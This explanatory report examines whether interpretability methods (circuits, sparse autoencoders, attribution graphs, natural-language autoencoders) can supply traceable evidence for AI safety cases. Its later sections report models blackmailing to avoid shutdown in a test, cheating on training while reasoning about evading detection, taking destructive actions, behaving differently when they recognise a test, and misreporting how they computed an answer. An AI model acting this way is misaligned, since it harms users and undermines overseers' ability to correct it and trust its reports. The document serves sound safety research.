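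The score also depends on whether the leads are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's leads on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average lead by the model's gives 2 ÷ 2.25, or 89%. Averaging the two sentences' percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. On real sentences, Miller and colleagues found individual scores as extreme as tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences, which would matter to an assessor worried about rare failures.

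Some of this variation arises because different ablations test different things. Miller and colleagues show this with the compiled network that computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only each letter's position, which is the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero removes that information and breaks the network, which suggests that the connection belongs to the circuit. But replacing its activity with activity from another input changes nothing, which suggests that it doesn't belong. Both results are correct, so analysts have to decide beforehand whether working out the position is part of the behaviour they want to explain.

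The wrong choice of intervention can produce a false explanation of what neurons do. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in a small language model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. Replacing their activity with activity from questions about other capitals barely changed the answers. The neurons had nearly the same values for every question, and the model relied on those values being there, not on the neurons holding knowledge about the city in question.

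### What two analysts would file

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much such choices would affect an official document. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation that includes the system's general logic. Mahale searched for the Mary and John circuit in GPT-2 Small with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published tools, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a standard statement about which layers contribute most and how many components are involved.

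In 73.2% of pairs, the two analyses led to different statements. The most common statement, reached in 41% of the analyses, was that many components in the early layers were responsible for the behaviour. The next most common, reached in 28%, was that a few components in the late layers were responsible. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

The headline figure probably overstates how much competent analysts would disagree. It gives every published setting equal weight, although settings designed for different questions should give different answers. Much of the disagreement also comes from comparing circuits of different sizes. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and considered only the layers in the statement, 27% of pairs still disagreed. Random circuits of the same size disagreed more often, so the analyses found something real. The study covers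 one small model and one task, but it is the task researchers have examined most.

### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

In a small enough network, researchers can list every candidate explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to give 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Several algorithms do this. Two of them are:

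(x or y) and not (x and y)

(x and not y) or (y and not x)

The formulas "(x or y) and not (x and y)" and "(x and not y) or (y and not x)" both compute exclusive or, but through different intermediate steps. When both inputs are 1, "x or y" and "x and y" are both true, while "x and not y" and "y and not x" are both false.

The researchers tested the two usual ways of finding an explanation. In the first, they looked for circuits that gave every right answer on their own, and found 85. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logical step consistent with its activity, and found an average of 536 per circuit. In the second, they started from an algorithm and looked for neurons whose activity they could swap between inputs with exactly the effect the algorithm predicts. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 different ways to match them to neurons, with at least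 one for each.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the approach that starts from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts from algorithms. No network had only one circuit explanation.

Some of the 85 circuits would probably fail a completeness test, because they only had to give the right answers when separated from the rest of the network. The 159 matches are more worrying because they passed tests that involved intervening on the whole network. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer explanations, so a large model that uses its neurons more efficiently may also have fewer explanations for each behaviour. But Méloux and colleagues found no further significant drop beyond four tasks.

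Yavuz found similar ambiguity in language models with one to two billion weights. The models answered questions that lead from *The Lion King* through its main character, Simba, to the villain, Scar. When Yavuz copied in the activity of 12 neurons from a simpler question whose answer is Simba, the model usually changed its answer from Scar to Simba. Yavuz could test all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Across three models and similar questions on other subjects, the full group changed the answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer alone. A trace link to either subset would look well supported, but neither would be the only correct link.

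### When the mapping does the work

Causal abstraction is the formal test of whether a network implements an algorithm. In the landing gear example, the algorithm might have two intermediate variables, "a leg is unlocked" and "the aircraft is low and slow", and give a warning when both are true. The test then works as follows:

1. Analysts choose a mapping that assigns part of the network's activity to each variable.
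2. They run the network on an aircraft that is low and slow with its legs locked, and on one that is high and fast with a leg unlocked. Neither should trigger a warning.
3. They take the activity assigned to "a leg is unlocked" from the second run and insert it into the first.
4. In the algorithm, both variables are now true, so the network should give a warning.

They repeat this with many pairs of inputs. The network implements the algorithm under a mapping τ if, for every permitted swap,

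τ(network after the swap) = algorithm after the same swap

A variable may be spread over many neurons, so analysts usually transform the activity before the swap and reverse the transformation afterwards. Most use only linear transformations, such as rotations, but the definition allows any reversible one.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if arbitrary transformations are allowed, any network that solves a task implements any algorithm for that task, which makes the test almost meaningless. The proof mainly assumes that no layer loses information about the input, that each layer can still lead to every output, and that the network has enough neurons for the algorithm's variables. Roughly, if a layer still contains the whole input, a complicated enough transformation can compute what the algorithm would output after a swap and insert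 whatever activity produces that output, so the transformation does the computing that analysts attribute to the network.

This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible transformations on language models with random weights, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. The models could not complete the sentences, yet they passed 100% of the swap tests for an algorithm that can.

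According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), the theorem strengthens an old philosophical argument that almost any system trivially implements any computation. Causal abstraction is already a causal condition, the kind of condition philosophers had presumed would block the argument.

### Dictionaries and replacements that differ from run to run

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem at the level of single features, because their dictionaries vary with the random seed. To measure the overlap, Paulo and Belrose paired each feature in one dictionary with its best match in another. They counted a feature as shared only if the pair had a similarity of at least 0.7 in both the pattern that activates the feature and the pattern it writes back. The overlap was 30% in Llama 3 8B, the largest model they tested, with dictionaries of 131,000 features, and 42%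 in the much smaller Pythia 160M, with about 33,000. Even across nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the others.

Some unmatched features still had accurate descriptions, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. An analyst who trains only one dictionary will therefore miss real patterns. Older types of autoencoder agree more, and earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller dictionaries found over 90% overlap. Barez and colleagues note that broad groups of related features may be more consistent than individual ones. An assessor could therefore trust an entry about "painted lines" in general more than one about feature 4,812.

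A replacement model, which imitates part of a network in a more readable form, can also be right about the outputs and wrong about the mechanism. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives an example from Anthropic. The original network takes a list of numbers and removes their minus signs, handling each number separately:

output = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Olah trained a transcoder, a sparse network that predicts a layer's output from its input, to imitate this. When the training inputs were varied, it learned the same mechanism. But when one input, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), made up about 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature that recognised this input and produced the whole answer. Training rewards transcoders for using few active features, and this solution used one instead of three.

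The answer for that input is right, but the original network does nothing special with it. If the first number drops from 1 to 0.5, the original network changes only its first output. A feature that responds to the sum of the first three numbers, minus 2, would on its own lower all three outputs to 0.5. Olah found that training the transcoder to match how the original responds to small changes largely removed the memorised feature. Olah presents this result as preliminary and doubts that an exact match would be desirable in real models.

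*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a related failure in the tool used to build attribution graphs of language models. In a small logical network with a known mechanism, the transcoders replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same outputs. A safety reviewer might need to check those missing intermediate steps. Networks trained to be readable may also have this problem. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication of OpenAI's work on models with few connections, presents evidence that the circuits found in those models do not match what the models compute.

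### Would any reply satisfy a traceability requirement?

One reply is to restrict the mappings. Sutter and colleagues found that linear transformations tracked the model's performance during training much more closely than flexible ones did. But they could not formally justify preferring linear ones, and there is evidence that networks store some concepts nonlinearly. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even some linear mappings can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable analysts are looking for. The 159 matches that Méloux and colleagues found needed no transformation of the neurons, so restrictions that rule out absurd explanations can still leave many reasonable ones.

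Analysts can also require an explanation to make correct predictions on new inputs. This exposes some false explanations. For example, the transformations that Sutter and colleagues trained on one set of names failed on new names. Wang and colleagues predicted from their circuit that an extra sentence repeating "Mary" should confuse the model, because the circuit relies on finding the repeated name. Adding such sentences raised GPT-2's error rate from 0.7% to 23%, while an extra "John" had no such effect. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit. Any explanation in a safety case should pass such tests, but they cannot distinguish two algorithms that give the same output for every input.

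The remaining option is to accept several explanations as long as they agree on what matters for safety. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different basic quantities but make identical predictions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that different circuits can carry out the same mechanism, just as different biological structures can perform the same function. Whether they do must be checked case by case, since Mahale found that the competing circuits for the Mary and John task hardly agreed in function either. Agreement on outputs is not enough, because the clock and pizza accounts of modular addition both give correct answers but imply different weak points for an assessor to test.

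Mahale proposes a rule that could make this option workable. Evidence is fit to file if the most common statement accounts for a large enough share of all defensible analyses:

share of the most common statement ≥ 1 − α

where α is the disagreement a regulator will tolerate. At a tolerance of 20%, the statement would need 80% of the analyses, and the Mary and John circuits reached 41%. A statement about behaviour might do better than one about layers. Analysts of the runway detector could disagree about which neurons measure brightness and still all conclude that the score drops at dusk.

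That conclusion would support a safety claim, but traceability also requires locating the implementation within the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions need not establish where the network represents each variable. A team could respond by linking a requirement to every location identified in any accepted explanation. This is less precise than a link to a line of code, but it records the ambiguity, and it would satisfy traceability from requirement to implementation if the team fixed its ablations and permitted mappings in advance.

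The opposite direction, from implementation to requirement, is much harder to satisfy. A component that one explanation leaves out may be essential in another, so reviewers cannot dismiss it after a single analysis. They would have to show that the components outside all the accepted explanations do not matter, even in combination. Wang and colleagues' completeness test is a limited version of that check, and their circuit failed it even though it included the backup heads.

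## Observation of large language models: how much of the computation has been explained

The Mary and John circuit covers one kind of sentence in a small, old model, and researchers needed a whole paper to describe it. An assessor of a commercial language model needs a method that works on any prompt and finds the mechanism without anyone guessing it first. Anthropic published the best-known attempt at such a method, the attribution graph, in March 2025.

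### How to build an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the time Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. One of their prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The work goes like this:

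1. The researchers train a replacement model. They keep the original's attention heads but replace its neurons with 30 million features. Training rewards the features for reproducing what the neurons contribute to each layer, and penalises having many features active at once.
2. They run the prompt through both models. Wherever the replacement differs from the original, they add the difference back as an "error node", which nobody can interpret. They also copy the original's attention patterns, meaning which earlier words each head drew on. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the original's output for this prompt.
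3. They trace which features drive which others, working back from the answer.
4. They prune the graph, removing features and connections that contribute little to the answer.
5. They read texts that activate each remaining feature, give it a label, and group similar features by hand under headings such as "Texas" or "say a capital".
6. They test the resulting story by changing those features in the original model.

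The third step is simple arithmetic, because the researchers have fixed everything in the replacement that could complicate it:

influence of feature s on feature t = activity of s × weight from s to t

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Texas" has an activity of 2.0 and a weight of 0.6 to "say Austin", so it contributes 1.2. "Say a capital" contributes 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and an error node contributes 0.2. "Say Austin" then receives 2.0 in total, and the error node's tenth of that is unexplained.

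For the Dallas prompt, the graph showed a two-step path, in which Dallas led to Texas and then Texas and "capital" together led to Austin, as well as a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. The interventions supported this. Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name other state capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

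### How much a graph accounts for

The second step produces an exact match by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Without the corrections, the best replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model chose the same next word as the original on only 50% of a varied set of prompts. To avoid trivial cases, Ameisen and colleagues included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

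They also made the same internal changes in the corrected replacement and in the original. One layer later, the effects had a similarity of about 0.8 out of 1, and the differences grew from layer to layer. A long chain of features in a graph is therefore less trustworthy than a short one, even apart from the risk that the replacement has learned a different mechanism.

Pruning the graph loses more of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for one prompt that asks for an acronym. The completeness score measures the share of the input to the important nodes that comes from features still in the graph, rather than from error nodes and removed parts.

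| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The diagrams shown in the two papers are smaller still. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain, because the diagrams omit "boring" but necessary parts, such as the features that recognise a prompt as a maths problem. Omitting them is reasonable in a scientific paper, but they matter in a safety record, since a model that fails to recognise the kind of problem will apply the wrong mechanism to it.

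Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in those cases, their findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The quarter is an informal estimate for prompts they chose themselves, so an assessor can't use it to estimate what share of ordinary use the method could explain.

Two medical examples show a success and a partial failure. In the first, a pregnant patient has high blood pressure and pain under the ribs, and the model suggests asking about visual disturbances. The graph ran through features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentions. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem. In the second, a man has swollen ankles and shortness of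 breath, and the model suggests asking about chest pain. The question helps distinguish two heart conditions, but the researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model chose it for that reason.

The work is also slow. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person can often see the overall picture within one or two hours, not counting validation, and Anthropic reports a few hours for prompts of only tens of words. At two hours each, 10,000 test prompts would take one person about ten years of working time. At the same success rate, the analyst would gain some insight into 2,500 of them.

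### The model's own account of an addition

Asking a model how it reached an answer would be much quicker than tracing the computation. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, then asked the model how it had done so. The graph from the trace showed two main parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer, going from "something near 36 plus something near 60" to "the sum is near 92". The other worked out only the last digit, using a feature that acts like an entry in a memorised table: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, the two paths gave 95.

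When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the graph contained no sign of it. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process that nobody described to it.

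The model's account would direct testing to the wrong places. An assessor could easily accept it, because it is clear, gives the right answer and describes a method that works, and would then look for dropped carries. The traced mechanism could instead fail when its estimate of the answer's size is too rough to determine the tens digit. In another case, researchers observed the model starting from a target answer and working backwards to invent an intermediate result that would lead there. A rationale supplied by the model therefore needs the same independent evidence as one supplied by an analyst.

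The traced account also has weaknesses. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. But when they suppressed the features for a final 9, it answered 91, where the same reasoning would give 92. Lindsey and colleagues, in a joint report with other laboratories, cite evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry, much like the clock method in small networks. The graphs show table entries instead, possibly because the replacement model's training preserves information but not geometry.

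The same table entry was also active in texts that have little to do with arithmetic. One was a list of academic references, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 plus 36 is 1995. Swapping in the entry for 9 plus 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. A shared routine in a conventional program can also serve many requirements, but its callers are listed in the code. Analysts found this entry's other uses by looking through texts that activated it.

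### Attention and ordinary neurons

The first graphs copied the attention patterns, so they did not show why an attention head drew on one word rather than another. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed only that the model answered "B" because it had attended to the letter B.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) filled part of this gap. An attention head compares the current position in the text with each earlier one and gives each pair a score. The researchers split this score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position. In the example, the heads were responding to a "correct answer" feature at "1945". When the researchers suppressed that feature there and added it to one of the wrong options, the model chose that option.

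The extension has drawbacks. It uses a different kind of feature, so the influence of one feature on another can no longer be calculated by simple multiplication, and a graph may be even more specific to its prompt. It also doesn't automatically show why a head ignored the other positions. In some tests the researchers had to change between 3% and 10% of all heads to get an effect, because other heads compensated for the changed ones, as the backup heads did in GPT-2.

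Other researchers have questioned whether analysts need a replacement model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons of neurons with features measured the neurons in the wrong place, after the layer had mixed their signals. Measuring each neuron's own activation instead gave circuits about 100 times smaller. When they also used a better method for estimating each neuron's influence, the circuits were about as small as those made of autoencoder features.

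Their main test was grammatical agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, for example whether "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have" or "has". When the researchers set all but about 200 neurons to their average values, the model's preference stayed almost exactly the same. Setting only those 200 to their average values removed nearly all of the preference. They also found small groups of neurons for the steps in the state-capital task, such as the step from a city to its state.

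A circuit of neurons helps traceability because neurons are part of the network that the developer will deliver, whereas features belong to an auxiliary model that may come out differently with another random seed. It also has no error nodes. However, Arora and colleagues treat attention patterns as fixed when they estimate influence, as in the first graphs, and their grammar sentences follow four templates. A neuron that takes part in several unrelated behaviours is still hard to describe in a sentence that a reviewer could check.

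### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In the same month that Anthropic published its graphs, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave their reasons in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025). They had tried to detect prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful, including kinds of prompt that were absent from the training examples. They compared autoencoder features with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's raw activations:

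harm score = w₁ × activation₁ + w₂ × activation₂ + …

The probe was nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt. The best single feature did much worse. A combination of about twenty features fitted the training examples but generalized less well to new ones. Training the autoencoder on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap. The team suspected that the dictionaries miss some concepts and represent others noisily, and that features with apparently clear meanings often stay inactive when they should respond. They still found autoencoders useful for exploring unfamiliar data, including spotting flaws in their own test sets.

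In December 2025 the team went further in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, giving up complete reverse engineering as its main goal to work on specific safety problems where it could measure progress. Barez and colleagues now treat "pragmatic" and "ambitious" interpretability as separate orientations within the field.

A probe cannot replace a trace link because it doesn't show whether the network uses the information about harmful intent when it refuses a request. DeepMind's result is still evidence against treating a dictionary of features as an inventory of a network's parts, because the features only partly captured information that the network held. And if a leading team no longer aims for full reverse engineering, fewer people are working on the methods that a developer would need to produce a complete record.

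### Features tied to unsafe behaviour

Autoencoders had a clearer success at OpenAI a few months later. Researchers had found that training a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. The researchers compared the activity of autoencoder features before and after the harmful training, picked out the features whose activity had increased most, and intervened on them to test their effects.

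The feature with the strongest effect was most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the retrained models reduced them. Its activity also helped predict which retrained models would have the problem. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored normal behaviour.

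This comes close to a useful entry in a hazard analysis. It includes a named internal pattern, a hazard the pattern contributes to, evidence from interventions in both directions, and a remedy. But the researchers had caused the problem themselves and had the earlier model for comparison. Other features also contributed, and the researchers didn't trace how the persona feature leads to any particular answer.

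The label on such a feature can also mislead. A study that Anthropic describes as preliminary, in the May 2026 issue of its *Circuits Updates*, examined two features that were active when a model answered that grass is green. Judging from their example texts, both seemed to stand for "green". Suppressing the first changed the answer to "red", but suppressing the second did not affect that answer. The second turned out to concern the numerical codes for colours, and suppressing it changed the model's answer to a question about the code for green.

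The researchers then applied this to a test in which a model can use evidence of an affair to blackmail the person who plans to shut it down. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the test and refuses. Several features seemed to mean "desperation", but strengthening only one of them made the model blackmail the person. That feature was connected to later features about acting on desperation, and the others to features about discussing it.

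In general, looking at these later connections helped only a little. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank similar-looking features by how likely each was to affect the answer, in ten groups of three to five. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.5, it scored 0.45 with the standard descriptions and 0.36 with the connections added.

### Turning internal states into words

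A long conversation can activate thousands to millions of features, many of them about syntax, and an auditor can't read that many. A study in the June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) therefore averaged a model's activity over a whole message before extracting features. An AI judge preferred the resulting descriptions 77% of the time. But they were less specific. The judge could use them to pick the right message out of ten 74% of the time, compared with 95% for ordinary features.

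Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, dispense with a fixed dictionary. They train two copies of a language model together. The first turns an internal state into a short text, and the second tries to rebuild the state from the text alone. Training reduces

error = (original state − state rebuilt from the text)²

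The rebuilt states account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The researchers start the first copy with ordinary summaries and penalise it for drifting too far, which keeps the text readable, but it still contains false details. For instance, the description of a passage about a dynasty may name a king the passage never mentions. Claims that recur across neighbouring words are more often right, so the researchers look for repeated themes.

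The method has produced at least one finding that an engineer could act on. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The texts suggested that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language well before it switched. This led the researchers to the training data responsible for the behaviour, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

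Another Anthropic paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduces a simpler tool called the Jacobian lens. Researchers measure how a small change in an internal state would change the model's final state, averaged over a thousand prompts. They use this average to turn any internal state into a list of the words that state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. When a model counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

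In safety tests, the lists sometimes contained "fake" or "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the test. Removing these patterns could bring out malicious behaviour not otherwise seen. But the lens mainly finds concepts that correspond to a single word or word fragment, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. The paper also reports that the lens cannot read most of the model's features, and that a model can still write fluently and draw many simple inferences when researchers suppress everything the lens picks up. A record based on the lens would therefore omit most of the routine processing.

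### Internal evidence in system cards

In September 2025, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a system card, a report on capabilities and safety tests, that made substantial use of evidence from inside the model. The model's outputs often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test, so its good behaviour might have depended on recognising tests. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to this recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. The experiment supported the narrow claim that recognising tests explained part of the good behaviour, and gave readers a reason to trust the behavioural results somewhat less.

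Later cards also used internal evidence to judge what lay behind bad behaviour. Anthropic released the card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the card, reports that patterns for rule violation, concealment and manipulation were regularly active while the model misbehaved, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of them. In one case the model cheated on a training task, and Anthropic reports that the text method revealed internal reasoning about how to avoid detection. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same set of summaries, notes that Anthropic knew the method could invent things but treated consistent mentions of a concept as solid evidence.

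In June 2026 Anthropic made a similar claim about Claude Mythos 5. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and interpretability analyses indicated that it was aware these actions were transgressive. Teaching a model the rules will not help much if it already represents its action as breaking them.

In all these cases the internal evidence established that something was present, which is much easier than showing that something is absent. Lindsey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that if their methods found no problem, this would justify only "a very modest update" in a safety case, because the methods might easily have missed the relevant computation. Newer methods capture more of a model's computation but still leave out much of it.

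Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, indicates how much weight the company gives such evidence. The third of its eight main claims is that undetected severe misalignment that appears across many situations is very unlikely. Four arguments support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of how the company trained the current models, and the alignment assessment. The alignment assessment includes internal evidence along with a large amount of behavioural testing. If an assessor rejected all the internal evidence, this fourth argument would be weaker, but the other three would be unaffected.

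The most recent card, for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, scores signs that the model internally treats a situation as a test. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge rates the transcript from 1 to 10 for these signs. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

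The figure is stronger evidence about the audit than about the model, because in a large minority of transcripts the behaviour may not show what the model would do in real use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, recognising an evaluation changes the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, since a reading that connects recognition to a choice doesn't show what the model would have chosen without it. A year earlier, Anthropic had run the kind of experiment that could help answer this on Sonnet 4.5, when it suppressed the patterns and counted how often the model misbehaved.

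## Analysis of safety arguments: how complete the reconstruction must be

How much of a network analysts have to explain depends on what the safety case claims. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a system is unsafe until the arguments show otherwise. An unexplained part of the network therefore counts against the developer, but only if it could make the claim false.

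### Three claims and what each requires

| Claim | What the evidence must cover | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| "This circuit checks whether a landing gear leg is unlocked." | The circuit itself, on the inputs it is supposed to handle | Changing the leg signal inside the circuit has no effect on the warning. |
| "Nothing can bypass this check." | Every route by which any component can affect the warning, for every permitted input | One neuron switches off the warning at low speed. |
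| "No mechanism in this model deliberately deceives users." | The whole network, or a limit on what the unexplained part can do | One such mechanism exists anywhere. |

Current methods can support the claim about the leg check. Analysts can test it with the swaps used in causal abstraction and ignore the rest of the network.

A claim that nothing can bypass the check is harder to establish. The neuron from the earlier example, which suppresses the warning below 90 knots, leaves the leg check intact, so the check passes every test at normal speeds. To rule out such a neuron, analysts have to work backwards from the warning and account for everything that can affect it. They could do this for ten neurons, but in a language model almost any component can affect almost any word, and other components may take over when researchers remove one, as GPT-2's backup heads did.

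A claim that no mechanism deceives users also needs a definition of deception that separates it from legitimate ways of withholding information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by Lee Sharkey and colleagues, lists as open questions whether analysts can verify that specific harmful mechanisms are absent, trace the mechanisms that caused a failure, detect when similar ones are about to activate, and check that a harmful one has really been modified.

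Developers have often avoided the problem by arguing that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, which Buhl and colleagues call an inability argument. Behavioural tests can support this argument without any account of mechanisms, but it works only for weak enough models. Bowman (2025) reports in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that current models can already do "a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitors them.

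### When 99% is not enough

Suppose the landing gear warning is allowed to fail at most once in every million times the crew needs it. The network contains a mechanism that wrongly suppresses the warning in one of every 100,000 such cases. Analysts miss this mechanism, write an explanation of the network, and run it in place of the network. The explanation gives the right answer 99% as often as the network does.

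| In ten million cases that need a warning | Number |
|---|---|
| Failures the requirement allows | 10 |
| Failures the rare mechanism causes | 100 |
| Cases the explanation gets wrong | about 100,000 |

The network fails ten times as often as the requirement allows, but the dangerous cases are a tiny part of what the explanation misses. Adding the rare mechanism to the explanation could even lower its score by 0.001 percentage points, because the explanation would then reproduce the network's mistakes. Ordinary testing would probably miss the mechanism too, since a random sample of 10,000 cases has a 90% chance of never triggering it.

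Agreement case by case is a better measure than average performance, because it gives a limit:

chance that the network fails ≤ chance that the explanation fails + chance that the two disagree

To meet the requirement using an explanation of the network, analysts must show that the explanation and the network disagree less than once in a million cases. If they rely on random samples, they need about three million cases without a disagreement. But three million successful tests of the network would show that it meets the requirement without an explanation. An explanation therefore reduces testing only if it gives a reason why disagreements cannot happen or shows testers where to look for them.

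The requirements for advanced AI may be even stricter. Buhl and colleagues give an example objective that limits the chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths to one in ten million per year. A trigger that is rare in ordinary use may also be common in an attack, because an attacker who knows it can use it every time.

### Listing every feature

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, proposed that identifying all of a model's features and going through them could support claims that the model will never do something. Olah (2023) explains in *Interpretability Dreams* that machine learning usually deals with averages over expected inputs, while a claim such as "this model will never lie" concerns the worst case on any input. Nobody can check every internal state, because the number of possible states grows exponentially with the size of the network. A complete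 list of features might give analysts something finite to check instead. Olah calls this idea vague and highly speculative.

The main obstacle in 2022 was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their patterns overlap. Sparse autoencoders try to separate these patterns, but the resulting list of features is very long. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, by a researcher at Google DeepMind, notes that Anthropic built a dictionary of 34 million features and speculated that there might be orders of magnitude more. At one minute per feature, 34 million would take one person about 280 years of working time. Features that are harmless alone may be harmful together, and 34 million features form almost 600 trillion pairs.

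Olah hopes that features belong to families, such as one feature per word per language, which would let reviewers check many at once. AI systems could also check features, but Olah questions whether people should trust them to audit other AI systems.

Another way to shorten the list is to look only for the worst features. In 2024 Roger Grosse of Anthropic sketched a safety case based on features "of high concern", such as one for the intent to carry out a harmful plan. The developer would withdraw the model if these features were active more than a handful of times in use. In *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, Goldowsky-Dill asked how anyone would find such features. A dictionary generally learns only patterns that occur in its training data, and the high-concern ones almost never occur in a model that is fit for use.

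Researchers could look for features of high concern using an earlier version of the model, transcripts of harmful behaviour from elsewhere, or a model they have pushed into misbehaving. Each option assumes that the same feature will be active when the finished model misbehaves on its own. Goldowsky-Dill thinks researchers could show that this is likely, but would struggle to be highly confident. The prospects are better for behaviour that is harmful only in some settings. For example, a model may lie harmlessly while playing a party game, and researchers could learn a "deception" feature from that. A reply on behalf of the sketch agreed that finding features of high concern is an open problem. According to the discussion page *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*, Grosse acknowledged that none of the three sketches in the post "fully succeeds".

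The Google DeepMind researcher's essay makes a more basic objection. A catalogue of features describes the whole model only if the model computes only with features and people can understand each feature by itself. But a program may use a counter to track how often it has repeated a step, and the counter means nothing outside that program. A chess player may move knights correctly without storing the rule anywhere, because the rule is implicit in many small habits. If a model's tendency to deceive were implicit in the same way, reviewers could approve every entry in a complete catalogue and still miss it.

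### Flagging unusual mechanisms

Paul Christiano and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded, proposed a method that needs no list of harmful mechanisms. Mechanistic anomaly detection works roughly like this:

1. Developers collect inputs on which they trust the network's behaviour.
2. They find an explanation of why the network gives its outputs on those inputs. People need not be able to read it, as long as a computer can apply it.
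3. For each new input, a program checks whether the same explanation accounts for the output.
4. If it does not, the program flags the output before anyone relies on it.

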